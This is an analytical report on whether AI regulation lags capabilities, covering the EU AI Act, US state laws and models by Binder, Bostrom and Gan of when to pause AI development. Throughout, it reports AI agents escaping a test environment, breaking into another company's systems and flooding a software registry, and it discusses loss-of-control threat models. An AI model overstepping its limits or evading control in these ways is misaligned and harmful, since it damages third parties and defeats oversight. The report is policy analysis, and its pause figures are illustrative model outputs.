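General laws already apply when a technology appears. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and Italy's data protection authority blocked it four months later under a European privacy law that had applied since 2018. Counting only laws that name a capability will almost always show a lag, since lawmakers rarely name something that doesn't exist yet.

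A general law can predate an AI capability without clearly covering it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and its related work discuss AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers in 2026. The institute thinks it is arguable that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US computer-crime law, covers these break-ins. But courts would first have to settle hard questions about intent and about a company's responsibility for what its agents do.

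### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. It sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them to do and put its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. According to The Japan Times (2023), the 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" once.

General-purpose systems fitted the proposal badly because their makers don't intend them for any one use. OpenAI had already offered one, GPT-3, to customers ten months before the proposal. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body that represents national governments), suggested excluding general-purpose systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the draft, under which releasing such a system would not in itself trigger any requirement.

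A year later the governments had changed their minds. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) describes a joint position that extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that other companies build into high-risk products, and left the details to a later measure. The Council dates this position to December 6, 2022, but Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported its adoption on November 18. The governments' first agreed rules for general-purpose AI therefore came either 12 days before ChatGPT's release or six days after it.

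The European Parliament acted later and went further. Generative AI had hardly featured in its plans in February 2023, but by mid-April members were rushing to rewrite the text. Agence Europe reported that on April 27 Parliament's political groups agreed that systems such as ChatGPT should meet extra requirements before going on sale. Germany, France and Italy objected in November, and the talks nearly stalled. According to Hogan Lovells, the compromise put stricter rules on the most powerful models than on the rest.

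*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) concludes that ChatGPT "caught European policymakers off-guard" and led to the separate rules for general-purpose AI. That is mostly right about Parliament and about how strict the rules became, but it overstates how surprised EU governments were, because they had agreed on weaker rules before ChatGPT came out.

The table compares the steps with two events. The second occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Most of the dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

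| Step | Date | Compared with ChatGPT's release | Compared with the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 21, 2021 | 19 months before | 5 years before |
| Governments agree on draft rules for general-purpose AI | November 18, 2022 | 12 days before | 3½ years before |
| Parliament and governments agree on the Act | December 9, 2023 | 12 months after | 2½ years before |
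| Act enters into force | August 1, 2024 | 20 months after | 2 years before |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2, 2025 | 32 months after | 11 months before |
| Enforcement of those duties starts | August 2, 2026 | 44 months after | Weeks after |

Whether regulation came before or after the jump depends on the row and on which event counts as the jump. The law deliberately left a year between the last two rows, during which companies had to meet their duties but the Commission could not yet punish them. For models already on sale in August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025), so the last date varies by model.

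Lawmakers have also moved some of the dates. The rules for high-risk systems were the core of the 2021 proposal, and most were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the change, citing technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

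The high-risk rules now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to AI in products such as lifts and toys from August 2, 2028, more than seven years after it. The rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added partway through the process, have applied since 2025. The Act's parts are taking effect in the reverse order of how much of the 2021 text they took up.

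In the law that delayed the high-risk rules, Parliament and the Council also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. The capability clearly came first. An app called DeepNude offered such images in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act and seven years before lawmakers added the ban. Copies kept circulating after its makers withdrew it.

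### The United States up to December 4, 2026

California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, on September 29, 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened it after lobbying by technology companies.

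New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The state opened its registration website on November 10. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

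In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had got into other organizations' systems without permission during tests. The table shows where each American measure stood in July, when the best-known incident happened, and where it stands now.

| Measure | July 2026 | December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force for six months | In force, with amendments in preparation |
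| New York's RAISE Act | Signed but not in force | Due to take effect on January 1 |
| White House accord | Not yet signed | Voluntary, with its first deadline on December 31 |
| Federal law on frontier AI | None | Three main proposals, none of them law |

Governors signed both state laws before the incidents, but only California's had taken effect by then. Neither law was well suited to what happened. California's law has four categories of reportable incident, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that three require physical harm to have occurred already. The loss-of-control category, for example, applies only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a material increase in the risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't judge with confidence. An agent that escapes its test environment and attacks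 another company will often fall outside all four. New York's law likewise covers loss of control and stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured.

The federal government acted after the incidents. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for all AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the deadlines that the White House gave on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due.

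*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals for a binding federal law that were before Congress or in draft on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which would have meant June 2028 if Congress had passed it on December 4. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

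### Do rules lag?

The responses to ChatGPT support the claim that rules lag, but the length of the lag varies enormously.

| Response | Time after ChatGPT's release | Law already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | 4 months | EU privacy law |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect | 8½ months | Rules on algorithms and on synthetic media |
| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 32 months | A proposal under negotiation |
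| US federal law on frontier AI | None after 48 months | No comparable law |

The technology was the same in every row, so its speed can't explain the differences. Italy's regulator could act under existing law. China had adopted rules on synthetic media five days before ChatGPT came out, and they covered software that writes text or converses like a person. The time a government needs to respond seems to depend mostly on how much usable law it has when a capability arrives, and on whether it wants to act. The US government ordered restrictions on access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 even though Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, which shows how much willingness to act matters.

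Measured lags are also easy to misread when one law covers many models. The EU's duties for general-purpose models started on August 2, 2025, which was 32 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and 29 months after it released GPT-4, but five days before it released GPT-5. EU lawmakers set that date in 2024 and never moved it, yet a chart of the three lags would seem to show them getting much faster.

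The claim holds best for binding rules that a regulator can enforce against a specific new capability. It fails for the July incident, because OpenAI already had duties under European law and California's law was in force. Whether those laws covered the incident is a separate question.

### Do rules come early and address the wrong thing?

The EU's rule on reporting AI incidents shows how an early choice can cause trouble later. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but it defines these only for AI systems, the finished products that the 2021 proposal was about. Lawmakers added the rules for models after ChatGPT came out and didn't adapt the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to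 the Institute for Law & AI, only harm to property could plausibly fit the July break-in, and in this part of the law "property" seems to mean physical objects.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with non-binding guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office, but it had not reported a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of software packages.

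The timing also leaves doubt about whether the Act covers the July incident. The Act mainly applies to models that a company has put on the EU market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI released a second model involved in the incident on July 9, after the incident had begun but while the other company's systems were still intact. Whether that model was on the market before the incident therefore depends on which part of the incident counts. The Institute thinks the released model's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act, including what the internal model did. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

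The American laws may have a similar problem with size. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model passed that threshold. As training methods improve, smaller models will probably overtake today's best, and a law with a fixed threshold will not cover them. The Institute recommends that developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whatever their size.

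These are mistakes of the kind Collingridge described, but early rules also helped. ChatGPT arrived while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and lawmakers agreed on rules for such models about a year later. Starting without a draft law would almost certainly have taken longer, since the Commission's first proposal took 32 months to become a deal. An early law that addresses the wrong thing can give lawmakers something to amend, but old definitions survive in provisions nobody thinks to check.

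The Centre for Future Generations says the AI Act took too long, but also that it may be premature, locking the EU into an approach that doesn't match how AI develops. Both can be true, because lawmakers can settle a law's basic design too early and still take too long to finish the details.

### Do incidents bring rules?

Lawmakers sometimes name the harm they are responding to. The EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent cites the spread of "nudification" apps as creating an urgent need. After the July incident, a California executive order directed state officials to recommend changes to existing law, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers a loss of control like the one in July.

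But the order of events doesn't show what caused them. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on August 2. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the two events together. Lawmakers had set the start date in 2024, so the incident did not prompt the enforcement, though someone with only the dates might think it did.

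The incident probably did affect what the enforcers looked at. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, after judging the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported further questions, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. The AI Office could ask these questions within months because the law already existed.

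Most of the main rules came before any such incident. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were all law by the end of 2025. The largest single change to the AI Act followed ChatGPT, a popular product that had not caused a disaster. So far, incidents have led more to changes in existing rules than to new ones. The White House accord may be an exception, because officials announced it about two months after the July incident, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the incident prompted it.

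An incident can also become public well after it happens. The May incident involving the software registry, and another in June involving an Australian government health website, came to light only after the July one. Legislators can't react to an incident until they hear of it, so the effect of incidents on rules depends partly on earlier reporting rules, which are fairly weak. New York exempts its incident reports from its public records law. California can share reports with legislators but gives the public only an annual summary that combines them. If a company reports a frightening incident in confidence, officials may respond, but voters won't know about it and so can't press them to act.

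The earlier four-state calculation assumed that a dangerous capability would triple the yearly chance of a rule. That figure is a guess, and the record doesn't contain the data to measure it. Measuring it would require several governments that had experienced an incident and several similar ones that hadn't, with enough time for each to pass a law.

### What so few cases cannot show

The cases aren't independent. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws cover the same few companies, and lawmakers copied from one another. Suppose five laws each came after the capability they address. Laplace's rule gives a 6/7 chance (86 percent) that the next law will too if the five are independent, but 2/3 (67 percent) if they were one reaction to ChatGPT in five places.

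An average of the time governments took to respond to ChatGPT leaves out the US Congress, which has gone four years without passing a frontier AI law, so the average makes governments look faster than they are. When patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers record that they survived for at least a certain time. Congress could similarly be recorded as taking at least four years, though that wouldn't show how much longer it will take.

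The record also leaves out capabilities that rules prevented or delayed. This biases it toward cases where rules came after capabilities, because a rule that comes early enough to stop a capability leaves little evidence.

Past regulatory lags also occurred when AI was progressing more slowly. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. If the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic spread to the whole industry and lasted, a lag of that length would include more than five years of progress at the old rate.

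## Should a slowdown of AI development come early or late?

If a law takes 32 months to catch up with a new kind of AI, a government can try to speed up the law or slow down AI development. The second option, called pacing, means deliberately delaying when developers build AI of a given capability, and a pause is the extreme case. Most people who favor pacing want to use the extra time for safety research, so they need to know when a month of delay would improve safety the most.

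### How long to wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the decision to launch superintelligence to that of a heart patient who can put off a risky operation in the hope of a safer method, but may die of the disease first. Damon Binder published the simplest model of this decision in 2021. It works like the earlier calculation of state and step risk, except that the launch risk p, the chance that the AI itself causes a catastrophe, falls at a rate r as safety research continues. Other catastrophes have a constant hazard rate d, and a successful launch ends both dangers.

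After a wait of t years, the chance of coming through safely is

e^(−dt) × (1 − p)

For people who have survived that long, waiting gains rp a year in launch safety and loses d(1 − p) a year to other catastrophes. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

p = d / (r + d)

Suppose the background hazard is 1 percent a year, and the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 20 percent a year. The best time to launch is then when the risk reaches 0.01/0.21, or 4.8 percent. The risk takes ln(0.5/0.048)/0.2, or about 11.8, years to fall that far.

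| Wait in years | Launch risk | Chance of another catastrophe first | Chance of coming through safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 18% | 5% | 78% |
| 11.8 | 4.8% | 11% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 18% | 81% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 26% | 74% |

The rule doesn't depend on the starting risk, so if a breakthrough halved the launch risk overnight, people following the rule would launch 3.5 years sooner, at the same 4.8 percent risk. A government that feared a war, and therefore estimated the background hazard at 5 percent a year, would launch after 4.6 years, at a risk of 20 percent. If several governments feared a war, the one that feared it most would launch first.

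Very fast and very slow safety research both shorten the wait. If the launch risk fell by 63 percent a year, the wait would be about four years. At 2 percent a year it would be 20 years, and at 0.5 percent it would be zero, because the risk would fall too slowly to justify waiting.

The model gives the length of the wait but not when it should happen. A year of delay in 2027 achieves as much as a year in 2035, because every year of research cuts the launch risk by the same proportion and all the danger from AI comes at the launch. In Bostrom's model, a late pause is better because safety research is more productive once the dangerous system exists. An early pause is better in a model by the economist Li Gan, which spreads the danger over the whole period of development.

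### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Without some drastic change in medicine, they will live another 40 years on average, which means a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

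If people can choose when to launch, the best time is when the risk of launching has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is today's death rate, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate of safety progress. This is almost the same as Binder's rule, but with people's ordinary chance of dying in place of the chance of a global catastrophe. With the same starting risk of 50 percent and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait is 7.7 years, when the risk is about 11 percent, compared with 11.8 years under Binder's rule. Valuing future years 3 percent less for each year of delay lengthens the wait to 8.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 5.8 years.

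So far r has been constant. Bostrom argues that it would jump once there is an AI ready to be launched as AGI, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. Before that, they have to guess which methods will carry over from weaker systems. After the jump, progress would slow again as they solve the easier problems. The last column of the table applies the simple rule, without discounting, to the rates in Bostrom's scenarios.

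| Time since an AGI-ready system first exists | Yearly fall in launch risk | Worth waiting while the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks or months | 70% | 2% |
| About the next year | 25% | 8% |
| Several years after that | 5% to 10% | 32% to 19% |
| Later | 2% | 54% |

Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent when the system is ready, falls to 33 percent during a four-month burst of progress, and falls to 25 percent over the following year. At 5 percent a year, further progress after that is worth waiting for only if the risk is still above 32 percent, so the best pause lasts 16 months.

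Bostrom often recommends speeding up before AGI, when the launch risk falls by only 5 to 10 percent a year. In the example, an extra year at the lower rate would cut the final launch risk by about 1.3 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, which would lower survival by about 1.9 points. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the risk started at 80 percent, a few years of slow research, before or after AGI, would also be worthwhile.

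Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Exemptions for national security could push the work into the military, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom thinks a leading developer that uses some of its lead to pause runs fewer of these risks, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. But the leader may be only a few months ahead.

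### Objections to Bostrom's premises

The most common objection is that the model gives no weight to future generations. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the risk of waiting is that something else wipes everyone out, and the chance of that is far lower than an individual's chance of dying. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, Binder's rule gives a launch risk of 0.5 percent and a wait of 23 years. Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is the whole of ethics, leaves analysis beyond that view for later work, and says the results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

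Existing people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom replies that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and these preferences may roughly cancel out. His reply addresses people's concern for their relatives, but not their wish for humanity to continue.

Because Bostrom allows the launch risk to mean the expected share of people who die, the arithmetic behind the 97 percent limit would also favor killing 97 out of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept this. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. With the medium value he takes from health economics, the limit falls only to about 93 percent, which few people would accept either.

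The model also treats death as the worst outcome, although a superintelligence that gave a few people permanent power over everyone else could be worse. Better medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, so fewer people would die during a pause. Bostrom tests an extreme case, in which the death rate drops to its post-launch level as soon as AGI is possible. The best pauses get longer, though not dramatically with a 3 percent discount rate. With a 1.5 percent rate, they can become very long when the risk is high.

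These objections mostly affect how long people should wait. Bostrom's preference for a late pause depends instead on an assumed burst of safety progress, which nobody has measured.

### Gan's case for an early pause

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the takeoff period, which runs from full coding automation (the Automated Coder) to AI that matches top experts (TED-AI). The danger is an irreversible loss of control, which can happen at any time during this period. Its hazard rate per month is

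[h(F) + k(F)F′] × e^(−S)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | AI capability, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI |
| F′ | How fast capability is rising |
| h(F) | Danger per month of having AI of that capability in use (a state risk) |
| k(F) | Danger per unit of capability gained (a step risk) |
| S | Safety knowledge gained so far; each extra 0.69 halves both dangers |

A pause sets F′ to zero, so the step risk stops. The state risk continues, but it shrinks as researchers add to S. A short pause therefore reduces the total hazard, per month of pause, by

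mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. A pause helps if the knowledge gained reduces the future hazard by more than the pause adds.

In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of 1.39. A company that pauses at the start and moves its capability researchers' compute into safety gains 0.186 units of knowledge a month. The pause adds only 0.002 a month to the hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The first month of the pause therefore reduces the hazard by 0.186 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.26.

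Over a 12-month pause, the company gains 2.23 units of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−2.23), or 0.107. The remaining hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.15, and the pause itself adds 0.01. The total, 0.16, corresponds to a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Under Gan's formula, the same pause leaves a much higher risk if it starts later.

| Start of the 12-month pause | Risk of catastrophe |
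|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| After month 16.7 | Higher than with no pause |

If development continues at full speed, the hazard rises from 0.005 to 1.2 a month, and three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. By then the current model is already dangerous to keep using, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

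Gan then assumes that AI progress makes safety research up to three times as productive, and that half of the knowledge gained at the start becomes useless by the end.

| Safety research at the end compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
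| Three times as productive | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A late start is clearly better only when both changes apply. More productive research later doesn't make an early pause worse, and a one-year pause at the start already removes almost 90 percent of the later danger. Even in the last row, waiting nine months improves the result by only three points.

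### Which inputs are guesses

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, which judged that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. It also judged that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated it and the government capped it.

Gan used the 40 percent figure to estimate how productive safety research is. The calculation treats the capped regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety research and no growth in compute. For that pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. If research is half as productive as this estimate, the 12-month pause with extra safety compute leaves a risk of about 37 percent instead of 15 percent.

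Gan chose the other inputs as illustrations, including compute that doubles every six months, equal amounts of state and step risk, and danger concentrated near the end. Many people would put the overall risk much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower total wouldn't change the best starting date, because it would shrink the benefit and the harm of a pause in the same proportion. The concentration of danger matters more, because if most of the danger came early, a pause would have to start sooner or do less good.

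### Where the two models disagree

Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting and Gan doesn't. This difference matters for waits of many years but hardly matters for a one-year pause. About 2.5 percent of people would die in that year, while the pause in Gan's main case cuts the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points.

The models differ in how well safety research on weaker AI protects people from stronger AI. In Gan's main case, a month of research achieves as much at the start as at the end, and none of the knowledge is lost. In Bostrom's scenarios, a month of research just after an AGI-ready system appears reduces the risk 11 to 23 times as much, on a logarithmic scale, as a month of research before it. If research reduced risk at a constant rate, early and late months would be equally valuable in Bostrom's model, as they are in Binder's, and the model would no longer support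 the advice to hurry and then pause.

Justifying a late pause takes stronger evidence in Gan's model than in Bostrom's basic model because part of the danger in Gan's model comes before the end. Developers who postpone a pause until their research is more productive have less protection in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, AI poses no danger during that time, so a rise in productivity is enough to justify waiting.

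The two kinds of pause may also be closer in time than "early" and "late" suggest. Gan's earliest pause starts at the Automated Coder, for which Kokotajlo's August median was November 2027. If such a system is enough like AGI to produce the burst of safety progress Bostrom describes, the best time to pause is about the same in both models. If researchers learn little until they have something close to TED-AI, the two pauses are separated by the whole takeoff period.

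In Gan's model, starting too early is also safer than starting too late. In the case that most favors waiting, starting nine months too early loses three points. In the main case, starting at month 15 instead of month 0 loses 35 points, and capability reaches only the halfway mark around then. An official watching slow progress for 15 months could easily think there was plenty of time left. Gan's figures leave out the political damage from pausing too early, though, which is one of the harms Bostrom lists.

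### Compute keeps growing during a pause

In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples each year, even during a pause. A company that stops for a year can then follow its original path exactly one year late, using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. It can spend the rest on safety or customers. The 15 percent figure depends on the company limiting itself to that original pace.

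The company might instead use half of its compute again, and go faster than it would have without the pause. People who oppose pauses call this spare capacity an overhang. Gan calculates that even if safety research achieved nothing and only speed changed, a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the company would spend less time with the most dangerous models. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk.

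This result depends on the assumption that each step forward is equally dangerous however fast the company takes it. If rushing makes the steps more dangerous, the benefit could disappear. Bostrom adds that people would have less time to get used to weaker systems before the strong ones arrived.

A steady slowdown is worse than an early pause if safety research doesn't work. Cutting the share of compute that goes to capability research from 50 percent to 7.7 percent lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30, so the company spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. If safety research is useless, this raises the risk by 5.4 points. A government that doubts the research will succeed has a reason to prefer the early pause.

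### Rivals who catch up

A leader can pause alone only for as long as its rivals need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. As the gap closes, it has less to learn, so it takes 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader would take only 4.4 months.

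Given these figures, a late slowdown is riskier for a country acting alone. If the leader slows down only near the end of the takeoff, the follower can catch up when both have very capable models. In Gan's simulations, two rules that slow the leader late, a monthly limit on risk and a lag on the models used for research, lower the leader's own risk but raise the risk for the world.

If both countries agree to pause, each must still be able to respond in time if the other cheats, and this gets harder as they accumulate chips. After a 24-month pause, the follower would have so many more chips that it would need only 5.7 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Each country then has to pay for more inspections to deter cheating. In Gan's example, both are willing to pay until the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement can last 25.5 months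 if both countries put matched, verified effort into safety research, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved instead. If that cost doubles, the agreement isn't viable even at the start.

In the AI Futures Project's story *AI 2040*, the United States and China pause for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. According to Gan, a pause that long would need much cheaper inspections or a limit on the growth of compute. Gan assumes the two countries' payoffs, so the 18.9-month figure is much less reliable than the direction of the effect.

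In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organization Forethought argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to slow down. Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. The American company could give up some of its lead to work on safety and then keep pace with a fraction of its compute. Since compute matters more as AI does more of the research, the United States could probably recover a lead that it lost early.

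Parrack's argument depends on keeping the compute and the models from China. If export controls fail, the nine-to-one ratio will shrink. If China steals the best model, it could close most of the gap overnight, as it does in *AI 2027*. Parrack sees the risk of theft as a reason to slow down early, because companies aren't on track to protect their models from a state and need time to improve their security.

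### The dispute in late 2026

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show how dangerous AI might behave. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models because they can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk.

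This is close to Bostrom's argument for waiting until there is a real system to study, except that Amodei thinks systems useful for this already exist. He is in a hurry because he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents, like the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

But in November, Amodei (2026) called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that AI can be built safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

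The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The reply says that governments should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks that a pause would show China that the United States is serious, and that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

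Much of the disagreement is about how fast safety research can progress. To cut the launch risk in Binder's model from 50 to 5 percent within two years, research would have to reduce it by 68 percent a year. That is about as fast as Bostrom's first burst of progress, which lasts for weeks or months. At the 20 percent rate in the earlier example, the same cut would take 11.5 years.

Gan's formula gives a figure between the two positions. A 12-month pause at the start would leave a risk of 15 percent. Reducing the risk to 5 percent would take about 19 months, and reducing it to 2 percent would take about 28. Both of these pauses are longer than the year a rival needs to catch up, which supports Lifland's view that one country can't make the risk very small alone. They are also far shorter than "many years". The formula assumes that every month of research is equally productive. With diminishing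 returns, the pauses would have to be longer.

Mild measures may delay AI development by less than the year Amodei hopes for. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research, as Amodei proposes, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months. Postponing a training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company that delays one visible step can still use its compute and its researchers' time for other work.

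Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei has to believe careful work and moderate caution can make AI safe, because Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front would otherwise be unjustified. This is a reason to want evidence from people outside the company, though it doesn't make the belief false. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back.

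Gan's model alone can't justify an immediate pause, because it begins with an Automated Coder, which companies may not have yet. If today's models are already good enough to learn from, a pause now would allow useful research while the state risk is low. If they aren't, it would use up some of the lead and public patience that a later pause will need. Diplomacy is still a reason to act early, because countries that start talking only when AI can do all the research may have just months to reach a deal.

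Lifland's fallback is closer to Amodei's position. If China refuses a deal and seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

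## How does the assumed order change what should be done first?

Gan and Bostrom give different advice about pausing because they assume different things about when safety research becomes productive. Plenty of other advice about AI also depends on an assumed order, which the adviser often doesn't mention. The order affects who should get a new technology first, which safety problems people themselves should work on, whether a government should begin at home or abroad, and how to plan for an unknown date.

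### Protective or dangerous technology first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. A government that blocks one therefore only delays it, but the delay can change which technology comes first. Bostrom would prefer superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which could produce terrible weapons. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them from those weapons, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

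Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 20 percent. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the other danger, so the chance of surviving both is 80 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive each in turn, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Nanotechnology first becomes the safer order if living with it would teach people enough to cut the risk from superintelligence below 11 percent.

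*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to governments and funders, arguing that they should advance technologies that reduce risk before those that increase it. Technologies that reduce risk include those that make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against it, or do the same job with less danger.

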